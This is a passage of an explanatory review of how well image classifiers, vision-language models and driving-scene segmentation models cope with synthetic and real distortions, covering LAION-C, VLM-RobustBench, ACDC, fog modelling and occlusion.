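| Mosaic | replaces each small square with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour | squares 4 and 28 pixels wide |
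| Glitched | shifts random rectangles sideways, separates the colour layers and adds horizontal lines | 4 rectangles shifted by 8% of the image width; 20 shifted by 200% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture as short line segments in the average colour of the area they replace | 224 columns in steps of 1 pixel; 60 columns in steps of 8 |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 and 1,000 shapes |
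| Stickers | pastes 16 by 16 pixel pieces of other photographs at random positions | 100 and 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 by 14 grid | by 50 grey values; by 150 to 255 |

The paper describes the mosaic setting both as the number of tiles per side and as the tile size. Only tile size fits the results, because accuracy falls as the setting's value rises.

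Mosaics and stickers add misleading detail, so a model has to use the whole picture. Glitches and vertical lines destroy texture, which many networks rely on. The two distortions that cover the object are severe even at level 1, where shapes hide 62% of it and stickers hide 66%. At level 5, shapes hide 93% and stickers hide 92%.

Li and colleagues applied all six distortions, at five levels each, to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, which gave 131,040 test images. They merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, because people can't reliably choose among hundreds of labels. They set level 5 so that either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized network, would do no better than guessing, which is right 6.25% of the time.

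### Checking that the distortions are new

The search of LAION-400M was one of three checks. In the second, Li and colleagues compared the models' scores on LAION-C and a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. The models did much worse on LAION-C, but this could be because its distortions are unfamiliar or because they destroy the information needed for an answer.

A training experiment helps distinguish between these explanations. Li and colleagues took ViT-H, a large network trained on two billion web images, and trained it further on about 336,000 images with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on vertical lines, from 70% to 97% on glitched images and from 45% to 81% on mosaics. The distorted images therefore still contained most of the information, and unfamiliarity explains much of the earlier failure. Vasiljevic and colleagues reached the same conclusion about blur in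 2016. But at the strongest mosaic setting, the retrained network still got only 48% right, so some of those images may no longer contain enough information. The results for shapes and stickers are less certain because the paper's overall and level-by-level figures disagree.

The third check used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network turns each image in two collections into a list of numbers, and the FID measures how much the two sets of lists differ in their averages and spread. The FID was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. However, a familiar distortion can also increase the FID if it is stronger.

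None of the checks shows that the training images lacked the six distortions, so it is safer to call the distortions rare than new. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established styles online, and the glitch software was inspired by a public program.

### Comparing models with people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. They also tested 19 students, who each classified 600 images. Each student sat in a dark cabin with their chin on a rest, saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Before the test, the students practised on clean images and on distortions other than the six being tested.

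The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large networks that learned partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures.

| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
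| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| **Mean** | **67.5** | **66.8** | **54.1** | **19.9** | **55.2** | **47.0** |

EVA-G beats the best human result by 12 points overall, but its lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions. On the other three (mosaics, lines and glitches), the best people average 64.0%, compared with 63.3% for EVA02-L and 57.7% for EVA-G. Whether models or people come out ahead therefore depends on which distortions Li and colleagues chose.

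The human scores also come from a small group. Each student saw two distortions, so only about six students saw each one. The "best person" column combines the top score on each of the six distortions, so 55.2% is not any one student's score.

A model can score higher without seeing the object better. When stickers hide nearly all of a boat, a visible strip of water may be enough to guess "boat", and Li and colleagues suspect that some models use the background in this way. Such a guess counts as correct in classification, but a car's vision system must also locate pedestrians.

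Models and people also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 60% of the images, they would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them. κ is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be, so if they actually agree on 64%, κ is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. Between people and models, κ ranged from about 0 to 0.45, where 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same images. A person supervising such a system could therefore catch many of its errors, but could not predict them well from which images look difficult. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini often named something shown on a sticker instead of what was in the picture behind it.

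### General robustness or practice?

Research on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, supports both explanations of a high score. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the choice of training images, rather than the size of the training set, the use of captions or the training objective. But *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) cites another study in which CLIP remained robust even after researchers removed the training images most similar to the test images. This work mainly concerns changes in the source or style of images, so it is only indirect evidence about blur and noise.

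LAION-C provides some evidence that practice with ImageNet-C's distortions doesn't fully explain scores on that benchmark. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models were in the same order on both. If ImageNet-C scores reflected only practice, they should predict the order on LAION-C's very different distortions less well. Still, about 130 of the 780 pairs were in the opposite order.

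Even LAION-C may resemble some models' training. Li and colleagues suggest that learning to fill in hidden parts of pictures could have prepared the EVA models for its shape and sticker distortions. This can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2 also learned that way and scored only 12% on shapes.

The difference between practice and general robustness matters for research because a high score on familiar distortions doesn't establish that a new network design copes with unfamiliar ones. For safety, practice may be enough, as in the factory with dimming lamps. A railway with a vibrating camera needs a model that handles motion blur, wherever it learned to.

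Web images may not match the conditions in which a model is used. Its training data may include many portraits with blurred backgrounds but very few blurred children at level crossings. Its developers usually can't say how often each combination of subject and distortion appeared, so a railway still has to test the model on images from its own cameras.

The artificial distortions have the opposite weakness. No camera will turn a street into a mosaic of other photographs, so a poor mosaic score is little reason to reject a model for a known environment. Some of the other distortions loosely resemble real scenes, such as bright and dark patches made by sunlight through railings, or a lorry carrying a large photograph of a face. Li and colleagues offer LAION-C as a stand-in for such unforeseen conditions, but they didn't compare its scores with failures on real cameras.

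The older distortions can still help find real failures. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers, including some trained on image-caption pairs, on 1,000 photographs that other researchers had re-photographed from a screen and from prints under many camera and lighting settings. For each classifier, they took the photographs it labelled correctly when clean, applied nine ordinary distortions at two levels, and ranked the photographs by the average probability the classifier gave to the right label across the 18 distorted copies. The lowest fifth contained 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. The lowest fifth by confidence on the clean photograph contained 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would contain about 20%.

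A tester who can re-photograph only 200 of 1,000 images would therefore do well to use synthetic blur and noise to help choose them, even if similar distortions were common in the model's training data. The ranking shows which images are at risk, but it doesn't measure how often the system will fail on the road.

### Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in words. *VLM-RobustBench* tested eleven such models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. It used 42 distortions at low, middle and high levels, and seven that are either on or off, such as mirroring, for a total of 133 settings. These include occlusion, rotation, darkening and added text, which ImageNet-C lacks.

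The models answered multiple-choice questions from two collections. The 869 questions from MMBench mostly require looking at the picture. The 532 questions from MMMU-Pro are at a professional level, with ten options each. Without the pictures, accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 percentage points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

If a model answers mainly from the text, distorting the image should lower its accuracy only a little. On average, Qwen3-VL-4B was slightly more accurate on distorted MMMU-Pro images than on clean ones. This doesn't show that its vision is robust to distortion, because having the images at all added only 7.1 points to its accuracy.

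The table shows some of the largest losses, averaged over the nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning first.

| Distortion | Setting | Points lost on MMBench | Points lost on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | high (6 times) | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic warping | high | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Zoom blur | high (10%) | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Flip top to bottom | on | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | on | 10.1 | 1.4 |
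| Glass blur | low | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Flip left to right | on | 6.9 | 3.6 |

By contrast, the strongest JPEG compression lowered MMBench scores by 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models. The paper concludes that vision-language models handle meaning well but are fragile when the spatial structure of an image changes. It suggests that such changes disturb the small square patches these models divide an image into.

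The test settings make this conclusion less certain. The strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale, which lies between the first two levels of ImageNet-C. The models may seem to tolerate noise partly because the test added little of it. The loss of accuracy from enlargement is also puzzling, since enlarging a picture need not remove anything. If the software cropped the enlarged picture back to its original size, only a thirty-sixth of the scene would remain, and the loss would come from the missing content.

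Some of the other losses may not be errors. The researchers kept the questions and correct answers unchanged, but mirroring moves an object from left to right, and inverting the colours turns a white car black. A model that correctly described the altered picture would be marked wrong. The image style category had the largest average loss, 5.3 points, and a strong distortion can also change a picture's style.

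### Does visible severity predict the damage?

Higher levels of distortion do more damage on average. Of the 378 combinations of model and distortion at each level, 2 lost more than 10 points on MMBench at the low level, 9 at the middle level and 38 at the high level. The pattern is less regular within a single distortion. The average rank correlation between level and loss was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, where 1 would mean that each step up always did more damage.

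Many of the exceptions may be due to chance. At the low level, 304 of the 378 losses on MMBench were at most one point, or about nine questions. A different sample of questions could easily change the order of such small losses.

Glass blur is a clearer exception. The InternVL models lost 9.8 points at the low level, 8.3 at the middle level and 7.1 at the high level, and the other model families showed the same pattern. The only setting listed for glass blur is the width of the smoothing. If the software scrambles the pixels equally at every level, more smoothing would partly hide the scrambling, so the "low" level would leave the roughest picture.

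Severity is an even poorer guide across distortions, since mild glass blur did far more harm than strong JPEG compression.

### Scores that hide how a model sees

*VLM-RobustBench* also reports an mCE, scaled by the errors of Gemma-3-12B on MMBench. Qwen3-VL-30B has the best score, 62.9, but its error on clean images is already 63% of Gemma's (9.3% against 14.7%). Each of the other models also has an mCE within about 7 points of its clean-error ratio to Gemma. The mCE here therefore mostly reflects accuracy on clean images, as Hendrycks and Dietterich found when they compared ResNet-50 with AlexNet.

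Letting a model reason before it answers can increase the accuracy it loses when images are distorted. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on clean images, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary version. But its largest drop under distortion was 23.1 points, compared with 9.0 for the ordinary version. Each version scored between 26% and 27% under its worst distortion, so the advantage of reasoning almost disappeared.

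A small loss can also mean that a model filled a gap from context. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) blurred parts of scientific figures. The best models lost 1 to 3 points out of 100 when they could infer the hidden part from the rest, and 8 to 10 when they could not. Inferring what is hidden helps a model read a chart, but in a street scene it may lead the model to describe what is usually there instead of what is there.

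### Compressed models on small devices

Developers shrink models to run on phones, robots and cars, either by using fewer parameters or by storing each parameter with less precision. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stored at 4 bits per parameter, with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters, each stored at 16 bits. Both models lost 3 points under a mild blur, roughly equivalent to level 2 in ImageNet-C.

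The test used only 100 images, and both models had answered correctly on the sharp version of each one. The true loss for each model could be anywhere from 0 to 7 points, so the result doesn't establish that the two are equally robust. Choosing images that both models got right also favours easy ones, and it excluded 62% of the images in one of the two datasets.

Erol then ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 16 bits on the same images and found no loss from blur, which suggests that storing it at 4 bits made it more sensitive:

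| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Sharp images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 100 right | 97 right |
| 16 bits | 97 right | 97 right |

But both versions got 97 blurred images right. The 4-bit version started from 100 only because Erol selected images it got right. The 3-point difference could come entirely from this selection, so the experiment gives no good evidence that compression harms robustness to blur.

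The confidence scores are more worrying for safety. On 2,000 questions about clean images, the compressed Qwen model had an average confidence of 99.9% but was right only 55.6% of the time. Part of this gap may come from how Erol calculated confidence for short answers. Even so, a device that used these scores to decide when to request human help would almost never request it.

### How far an edit moves the embedding

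A vision foundation model, such as CLIP, turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which other software uses to classify the image or estimate distances. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far nine common edits move the embeddings of six such models, a measurement that requires no labels.

They scale every embedding to length 1, so that all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1. They then edit an image at five strengths and find the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the edited versions. Its radius is 0 if the edit leaves the embedding unchanged and 1 if the embeddings spread evenly in all directions. For example, two embeddings 30° apart fit in a ball of radius sin 15°, or about 0.26.

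DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and CLIP ViT-L/14 are the same size, but which one is more robust depends on the edit. With JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP. With defocus blur, the order reversed, with 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP.

Larger movements generally came with larger losses of accuracy, with a correlation across the nine edits of 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the dataset and classifier. An engineer who has only unlabelled images could therefore use the radius to estimate which edits will reduce a given model's accuracy the most.

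The radius is misleading when used as the only target. When Liu and colleagues retrained CLIP solely to keep its embeddings stable under JPEG compression, the radius fell to 0.01, but accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 68.4% to 0.16%. The model apparently became stable by giving nearly all images the same embedding. When they also required the embeddings of clean images to stay close to the originals, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%.

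Liu and colleagues found larger losses from blur than Erol did. Defocus blur lowered CLIP's ImageNet score by 8.3 points and glass blur lowered it by 9.4. The two studies used different tasks as well as different models. CLIP had to choose among 1,000 classes, many of which differ only in fine detail, whereas Erol counted a caption as correct if it shared one content word with the reference. Blur can remove the detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog while leaving the animal recognizable as a dog.

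### What has changed since ImageNet-C

The biggest change is that models have become more robust. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61% of ImageNet-C's images and 80% of LAION-C's, while EVA-G misclassifies only 32.5% of LAION-C's. In 2018, people were still far more robust than networks, but on LAION-C the best models match or beat the best people, at least when the task is to name one object.

Glass blur, however, is still difficult. It was among the worst distortions for VGG-19 in 2019. It lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy the most of Liu and colleagues' nine edits, although frost and defocus blur lowered accuracy more on Food101, a collection of food photographs. Among the low-level settings, it also harmed vision-language models the most on average. Larger models are not reliably more robust. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* found large transformers the most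 robust overall, but Liu and colleagues found that embeddings moved more in the larger CLIP models and less in the larger DINOv2 model. In *VLM-RobustBench*, the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models each lost more than a tenth of their MMBench accuracy in 3.8% of settings.

Researchers still use the old distortions. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) includes 20 in the style of ImageNet-C, most of them at five levels. *StableVLA* (2026) applies ImageNet-C's distortions at levels 3 to 5 to models that control robots. It describes the test as strictly "zero-shot" because its own training excludes these distortions. But robot-control models usually start from networks trained on web images, so that earlier training may have included blur, fog and JPEG damage.

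## Synthetic and real bad weather in driving scenes

A carmaker can add computer-generated fog to a million clear-weather photographs, but real fog is scarce and photographs of it need labels. Labelling the 4,006 images in ACDC, a set of street scenes in bad weather or darkness, took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours in total. Synthetic distortions could save most of this work if scores on them showed how well a system performs in real bad weather.

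### ImageNet-C's distortions on street scenes

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied ImageNet-C's fifteen distortions to three sets of photographs. One set, Cityscapes, contains 5,000 street scenes from 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The widely used detector Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 36.4 on the clean Cityscapes images, but its mean over all distortions and severity levels was 12.2, a third of that. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, it kept half of its clean score. The many small objects in Cityscapes may explain the difference.

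Michaelis and colleagues then trained another copy of the detector on ordinary photographs and versions of them repainted in the style of paintings. To see whether the gain carried over to real conditions, they repeated the experiment on BDD100K, a set of dashcam videos, training on clear or daytime scenes and testing on the others.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With repainted images | Gain |
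|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, fifteen synthetic distortions | 12.2 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Cityscapes, strongest computed fog | 18.7 | 26.2 | 7.5 |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 28.0 | 0.4 |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | 0.6 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 1.0 |

Michaelis and colleagues conclude that robustness to synthetic and natural distortions is connected. The gains are all in the same direction, but those on real images are much smaller. The weather in BDD100K was also often mild. Rain lowered the ordinary detector's score by only 0.2 points, and they note that many images labelled "rainy" show only wet roads. Night was much harder, lowering the score from 30.0 to 21.5, and the repainted images recovered only 1.0 point of that loss. They count the fog among the natural distortions, although software added it to clear photographs.

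### Real fog, night, rain and snow

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) built a harder test, *ACDC*, from videos they filmed while driving around Switzerland. They recorded each video in only one of four conditions: fog, night, rain or snow. They kept the stretches where the condition was strong and chose about 1,000 images for each condition. Every image has a GPS-matched photograph of roughly the same place in clear weather.

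The clear photographs helped people label areas that they couldn't make out in the bad-weather image, such as a kerb under snow. A separate mask marks these areas, so a tester can check whether a network's confidence drops there. Sakaridis and colleagues tested DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network, with a score that rewards low confidence in unreadable areas and penalises it elsewhere. The network scored 67.8 with its own confidence values and 70.0 when they treated it as certain everywhere, so its confidence didn't help identify the unreadable areas in this test. Perfect knowledge of those areas would have raised the score to 73.3.

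The next table shows how four networks trained only on Cityscapes did on ACDC. The scores are IoU in percent, averaged over 19 classes such as road, car and person.

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |

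HRNet scores 80.4 on Cityscapes and less than half of that on ACDC. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained the same four networks on ACDC images, HRNet came first with 75.0. The bad-weather images therefore still held most of the information needed for the task.

Weather explains only part of the loss, because ACDC also differs from Cityscapes in its camera, country and share of rural roads.

### Comparing synthetic and real scores

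In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of test. They scored segmentation models trained on Cityscapes both on Cityscapes images with the fifteen ImageNet-C distortions and on ACDC. They applied the distortions only at severity level 3, judging level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They list 26 Cityscapes models, each a different combination of network design and backbone (the part that extracts features from the image), with designs dating from 2015 to 2023.

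They then calculated the correlation between the synthetic and real scores across the models. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The last column of the table converts each correlation *r* into the expected share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order, which would be 50% with guessing. The formula, ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, assumes normally distributed scores.

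| Synthetic distortion | Real images | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all fifteen | all of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 | 59% |

When Agnihotri and colleagues used each model's worst score among the fifteen distortions instead of the mean, the correlation with ACDC was slightly higher. They conclude that synthetic distortions are a reliable proxy and that "we do not need to go into the wild" to photograph bad conditions. Elsewhere, they limit this claim to comparisons between models and say that synthetic fog and brightness are inadequate.

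The correlation for snow is high even though the synthetic snow looks quite different from real snow. ACDC's snow scenes include snow lying on the ground, while ImageNet-C's synthetic snow imitates only falling flakes.

The correlations for single distortions are uncertain because there are so few models. Even if all 26 were independent, a measured correlation of 0.349 would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.65, and 0.680 with one from 0.40 to 0.85. The real uncertainty is larger, since many of the models are different sizes of one design. So it is unclear whether computed frost really predicts performance in fog better than computed fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the frost distortion may affect models much as fog does, because it lays a partly transparent photograph of frost over the scene. But fifteen distortions and four conditions make 60 possible pairs,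 and a few would match well by chance.

None of the fifteen distortions corresponds to rain, so the study has no separate figure for it. ACDC does not isolate blur, occlusion or glare. Some night scenes may contain headlight glare, but nobody can separate its effect from that of darkness. The overall correlation of 0.759 is therefore little evidence that a synthetic test would predict failures caused by a shaking camera, a half-hidden pedestrian or a low sun.

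### How real fog and darkness differ

Fog does two things to the light from an object. Droplets scatter some of it away before it reaches the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into the camera. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the standard formula for this:

*I* = *R* × *t* + *A* × (1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*).

*I* is the pixel's value in fog, *R* is its value in clear air and *A* is the brightness of the fog. The share of the object's light that gets through, *t*, falls as the distance *d* or the fog's thickness *β* increases. This formula for *t* assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere.

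Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat (pixel value 40) stands in front of a pale wall (140), and the fog has a brightness of 220. The table uses a *β* of 0.02 per metre, the strongest fog in Michaelis and colleagues' test.

| Distance | *t* | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 40 | 140 | 100 |
| 20 m | 0.67 | 99 | 166 | 67 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 154 | 191 | 37 |
| 80 m | 0.20 | 184 | 204 | 20 |
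| 150 m | 0.05 | 211 | 216 | 5 |

In real fog, a pedestrian is easy to see at 20 metres, but at 150 metres their coat is almost the same brightness as the wall behind them. ImageNet-C adds random haze to the whole image regardless of distance, so a pedestrian right in front of the car can lose as much contrast as a house at the end of the street. A model that handles pale, low-contrast images well can therefore do well on synthetic fog and still miss small, distant objects in real fog.

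Those distant objects include people. Sakaridis and colleagues trained and tested a separate DeepLabv3+ model for each condition. The average score over all classes was higher in fog (68.7) than at night (59.2), but the score for people was lower in fog (53.5) than at night (67.4). They attribute this to distant people being both small and low in contrast. An engineer who looked only at the average would think fog was safer for pedestrians than night.

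Brightness is an even worse match for night. ImageNet-C's version only makes images brighter, so Agnihotri and colleagues compared overexposed daylight scenes with scenes in the dark. Subtracting a constant from every pixel wouldn't simulate night either, because it leaves the differences between pixels unchanged until pixel values reach 0, whereas nightfall changes where the light comes from. The sky goes dark, street lamps and headlights create bright patches and hard shadows, and a sensor that catches little light produces noise. The correlation of 0.270 mainly shows that brightening is the wrong distortion for this purpose. A better simulation of night might still work.

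### Ranking models and predicting failures

A correlation across models shows how well one test predicts the ranking of models on another, but not how well any of them will perform. Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 40 on synthetic distortions and 30, 25 and 20 in real weather. The correlation is 1, and a buyer who used the synthetic test would choose the best model. But if the buyer also took its score of 60 as a forecast, they would expect twice the score it achieves in real weather.

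A tester needs real images to fit the line that predicts real scores from synthetic ones. Even then, the line would predict average IoU, whereas a safety case depends on more specific measures, such as how often the system misses a person within braking distance.

The synthetic test's ranking of models is also less certain than "reliable proxy" suggests. At a correlation of 0.759, the test would put almost a quarter of model pairs in the wrong order. Most of these pairs would have similar scores, as do the few good models a carmaker usually has to choose between.

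### Whether clean accuracy explains the correlation

The better of two models on clear images will often be better on any altered images as well, computed or real. The two scores would then rise and fall together even if computed and real weather had nothing in common. Agnihotri and colleagues report no check for this. One way to do it is to calculate the partial correlation, which removes the influence of clean accuracy:

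(*r*ₛᵣ − *r*ₛ꜀ × *r*ᵣ꜀) / √((1 − *r*ₛ꜀²) × (1 − *r*ᵣ꜀²)).

Here *r*ₛᵣ is the correlation between synthetic and real scores, and the other two terms are the correlations of each score with clean accuracy. If clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.8 with both scores, the 0.759 would fall to 0.33, and if it had a correlation of 0.5 with both, to 0.68.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger study from the same research group, provides part of what this calculation needs. It tested 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, and found that models with better scores on clean images also tended to have better worst-case scores under distortion. The relation was strong for detectors. Clean accuracy is therefore a plausible explanation.

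Other evidence suggests that clean accuracy may explain some of the 0.759, but not most of it. HRNet has a high clean score, but before training on ACDC it did worse there than three networks that it beat after all four had trained on it. Brightening usually does less damage than the other distortions, so scores on brightened images should be close to clean scores, yet they hardly predicted scores at night. Agnihotri and colleagues already have the scores needed to determine how much clean accuracy explains.

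The type of network could have a similar effect. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found that models with transformer backbones, a newer design, were more robust to distortion than models with convolutional backbones. If transformers also do better in real weather, the correlation may largely reflect the gap between these two groups, and so be of little help in choosing between two transformers.

### New photographs and real blur

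*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* made the control for clean accuracy central to its method. One of its examples has two classifiers. The first falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new images, and the second from 90% to 76%. The second is right slightly more often on the new images, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. The study therefore calculates the effective robustness of a model,

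*ρ* = accuracy on the new images − the accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy reach there.

If ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy reached 70% on the new images, and those with 90% reached 80%, the first classifier would have a *ρ* of +5 points and the second −4.

On ImageNet-V2, the set of newer photographs, clean accuracy predicted the results of ordinary models almost perfectly. Most methods for improving robustness did not raise accuracy above that prediction. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, but the gains were small, at 1.5 points for several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Robustness to synthetic distortions predicted *ρ* only weakly at best.

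This finding provides little evidence about weather, though it is often quoted against synthetic tests. The study's natural test sets were new photographs of the same classes, household objects in varied settings, neighbouring video frames, and pictures chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. None of these sets isolates fog, darkness or blur, so there was no particular reason to expect robustness to synthetic fog to help on them.

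*The Many Faces of Robustness* isolated blur by collecting 1,000 blurry photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The photographs were found by searching Flickr for the class names together with the word "blurry". For eight versions of ResNet-50, the table compares the error rate on these photographs with the mean error rate on ImageNet-C's four blurs.

| ResNet-50 version | Clean error | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
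|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise in training | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Self-attention layers added | 22.4% | 62% | 56.5% |
| Stylised training | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% |
| Pretraining on ten times more labelled images | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.96. Clean accuracy can't explain this correlation, because the networks' clean errors differ by only 3 points and the network with the lowest blur error has one of the higher clean errors. This is better evidence about blur than the ACDC comparison is about weather, although all eight networks are variants of one design.

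The gains are smaller on real blur, however. The best version cuts the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by 7 on real blur. Across the eight versions, each point gained on synthetic blur comes with about a third of a point on real blur. A developer who reported only the synthetic results would rank the versions correctly, apart from a few close pairs such as AugMix and DeepAugment, but would overstate the benefit on real blur about threefold.

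### Distortions that use distance

If computed fog fails because it ignores distance, one remedy is to supply the distances. Kar and colleagues did this for *3D Common Corruptions*, a set of 20 distortions, most of which use the shape of the scene. Their fog follows the formula above. Their motion blur smears nearby objects more than distant ones, as a real moving camera does. For defocus blur, the software divides the scene into layers by distance, chooses a region to keep in focus, blurs each layer according to its distance from that region, and recombines the layers. To hide an object, the software moves the virtual camera until something else in the room blocks the view, instead of pasting a grey square over the object.

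Ordinary photographs have no distance measurements, so a neural network estimates the distances. On 1,280 images where the true distances were known, a model's errors with estimated distances and its errors with true distances had a correlation of 0.79. Hiding one object behind another requires a full three-dimensional scan with labels, which few sets of photographs have.

The new distortions change some comparisons between classifiers. ANT, the training method that adds learned noise, beats AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two perform about equally on the distance-based version. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix also helps much more on ImageNet-C than on the distance-based version.

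It is not yet known whether these distortions predict real failures better. Kar and colleagues checked the realism of their defocus blur against 200 images made with Adobe After Effects, a professional editing program. A model's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, higher than for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. But software generated both sets, and the researchers did not compare them with photographs taken through a real lens or in real fog.

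*SemSegBench & DetecBench* tested 61 detectors on both flat and distance-based distortions. Average scores on the two kinds were strongly correlated, so the paper advises researchers who only want to compare detectors to save time by using the flat ones. But the detectors failed almost completely on the distance-based fog and motion blur, while their scores on most other distortions were reasonable, though lower than on clean images. Testing only on flat distortions would therefore produce nearly the same ranking but miss these failures.

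Distance alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the fog that Michaelis and colleagues used also thickens with distance, and Faster R-CNN kept 51% of its score on clean images in the strongest version. The fog in the newer test may have been much denser. Kar and colleagues matched their severity levels to ImageNet-C's on indoor scenes, and the same setting could hide far more in a street scene.

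The formula can avoid such uncertainty because *β* can be converted to visibility, which people measure outdoors. If visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, it is about 3/*β*, so Michaelis and colleagues' three fogs have visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres. A carmaker could look up how often visibility on a given road drops that low, which it can't do for "fog, level 3".

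## Occluded pedestrians and masked faces

Fog lowers contrast across a whole street scene, while a parked van completely hides part of a pedestrian. Test results for how well software handles partly hidden objects depend on which objects testers count, which part is hidden and how testers combine results from easy and hard cases.

### What does the covering

Occlusion can come from a van or another person between the camera and the object, a covering on the object, such as a mask on a face, or dirt or water on the camera's lens. Testers often imitate all three with a plain grey square, which differs from each of them.

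| Cover | Edge | Position | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car in front of a pedestrian | sharp | mostly over the legs or one side | a real object in the same light as the scene |
| Mask on a face | sharp | always the lower face | cloth that follows the shape of the face |
| Dirt or water on the lens | soft | the same part of every frame | a smear, a dim patch or a warped view |
| Grey square added by software | sharp | anywhere | one flat colour |

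Dirt on a lens is too close to be in focus. If a speck is smaller than the lens opening, light from the scene still passes around it, so it dims a wide patch of the image without fully hiding anything. A thick layer of mud, however, can hide a pedestrian entirely. A water drop bends the light and warps or smears the view behind it. Dirt and drops stay in the same place while the scene moves, so software can look for a patch of the video that never changes.

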